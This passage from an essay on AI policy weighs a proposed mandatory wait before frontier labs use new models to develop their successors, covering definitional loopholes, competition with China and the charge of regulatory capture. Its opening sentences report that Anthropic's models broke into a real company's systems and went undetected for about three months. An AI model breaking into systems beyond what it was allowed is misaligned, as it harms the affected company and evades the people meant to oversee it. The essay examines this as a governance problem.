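Fourteen days is a short time to find one. Anthropic took about three months to discover that its models had broken into a real company's systems in April. A 90-day wait would have roughly covered that delay, but only if somebody had been looking, so the rule also needs assessors or mandatory tests.

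Two definitions could weaken the rule further. Anthropic's 14 days start after training, but Charnock and colleagues quote the company as saying that staff widely used Mythos Preview "during the later stages of its development". Unless the rule also covered unfinished versions, a lab could get much of the benefit before the 14 days began. The phrase "significantly more capable" is also open to argument. Model 2, for example, is only slightly ahead of Mythos 5 overall but much better at the lab's own technical work. A threshold based on general ability might let a model like this start work on its successor at once.

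### Cost, competition and the charge of capture

Competition is the most serious practical objection to waiting. According to Parekh, Amodei himself says that six weeks is a lot in this race, because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and their lead over China seldom exceeds six to twelve months. The Straits Times sees the gap between Anthropic's 14 days and the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends as a sign of pressure from investors and rivals. A company that waited alone would give its competitors time to catch up, which is the argument for making the rule a law.

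An American law would still not bind Chinese labs. Suppose a lab trains three significantly better models a year, each of which makes research 1.2 times as fast as the last. A 90-day wait for each model would set the lab back 45 days a year, or a quarter of a six-month lead. A country might accept that loss for a year or two while it sought an agreement with China. If each model doubled the speed of research, the annual loss would be 135 days, and the lead would be gone in 16 months unless Chinese labs slowed down as well. Amodei wants international coordination and tighter export controls alongside the wait, and the proposal depends heavily on at least one of them working.

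The political objection is regulatory capture, in which a company shapes regulation to benefit itself and burden its rivals. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used that term for the November plan, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). In September, Amodei had acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic's support for regulation had drawn the same accusation. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for his proposals outside Anthropic, although the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had quickly backed his September call to slow down.

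The charge is somewhat convincing about the parts of the plan that require licensed testers, audits and resident assessors, because Anthropic already has many of the staff and procedures for these, while a smaller company approaching the frontier would have to build them. It is less convincing about the wait. Parekh says the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and a wait sets a lab back most when its new model helps its research most, so the leading labs would usually lose more time than those behind them. Congress could partly answer the objection by having a public body, not the leading labs, decide which models are capable enough to trigger the wait.
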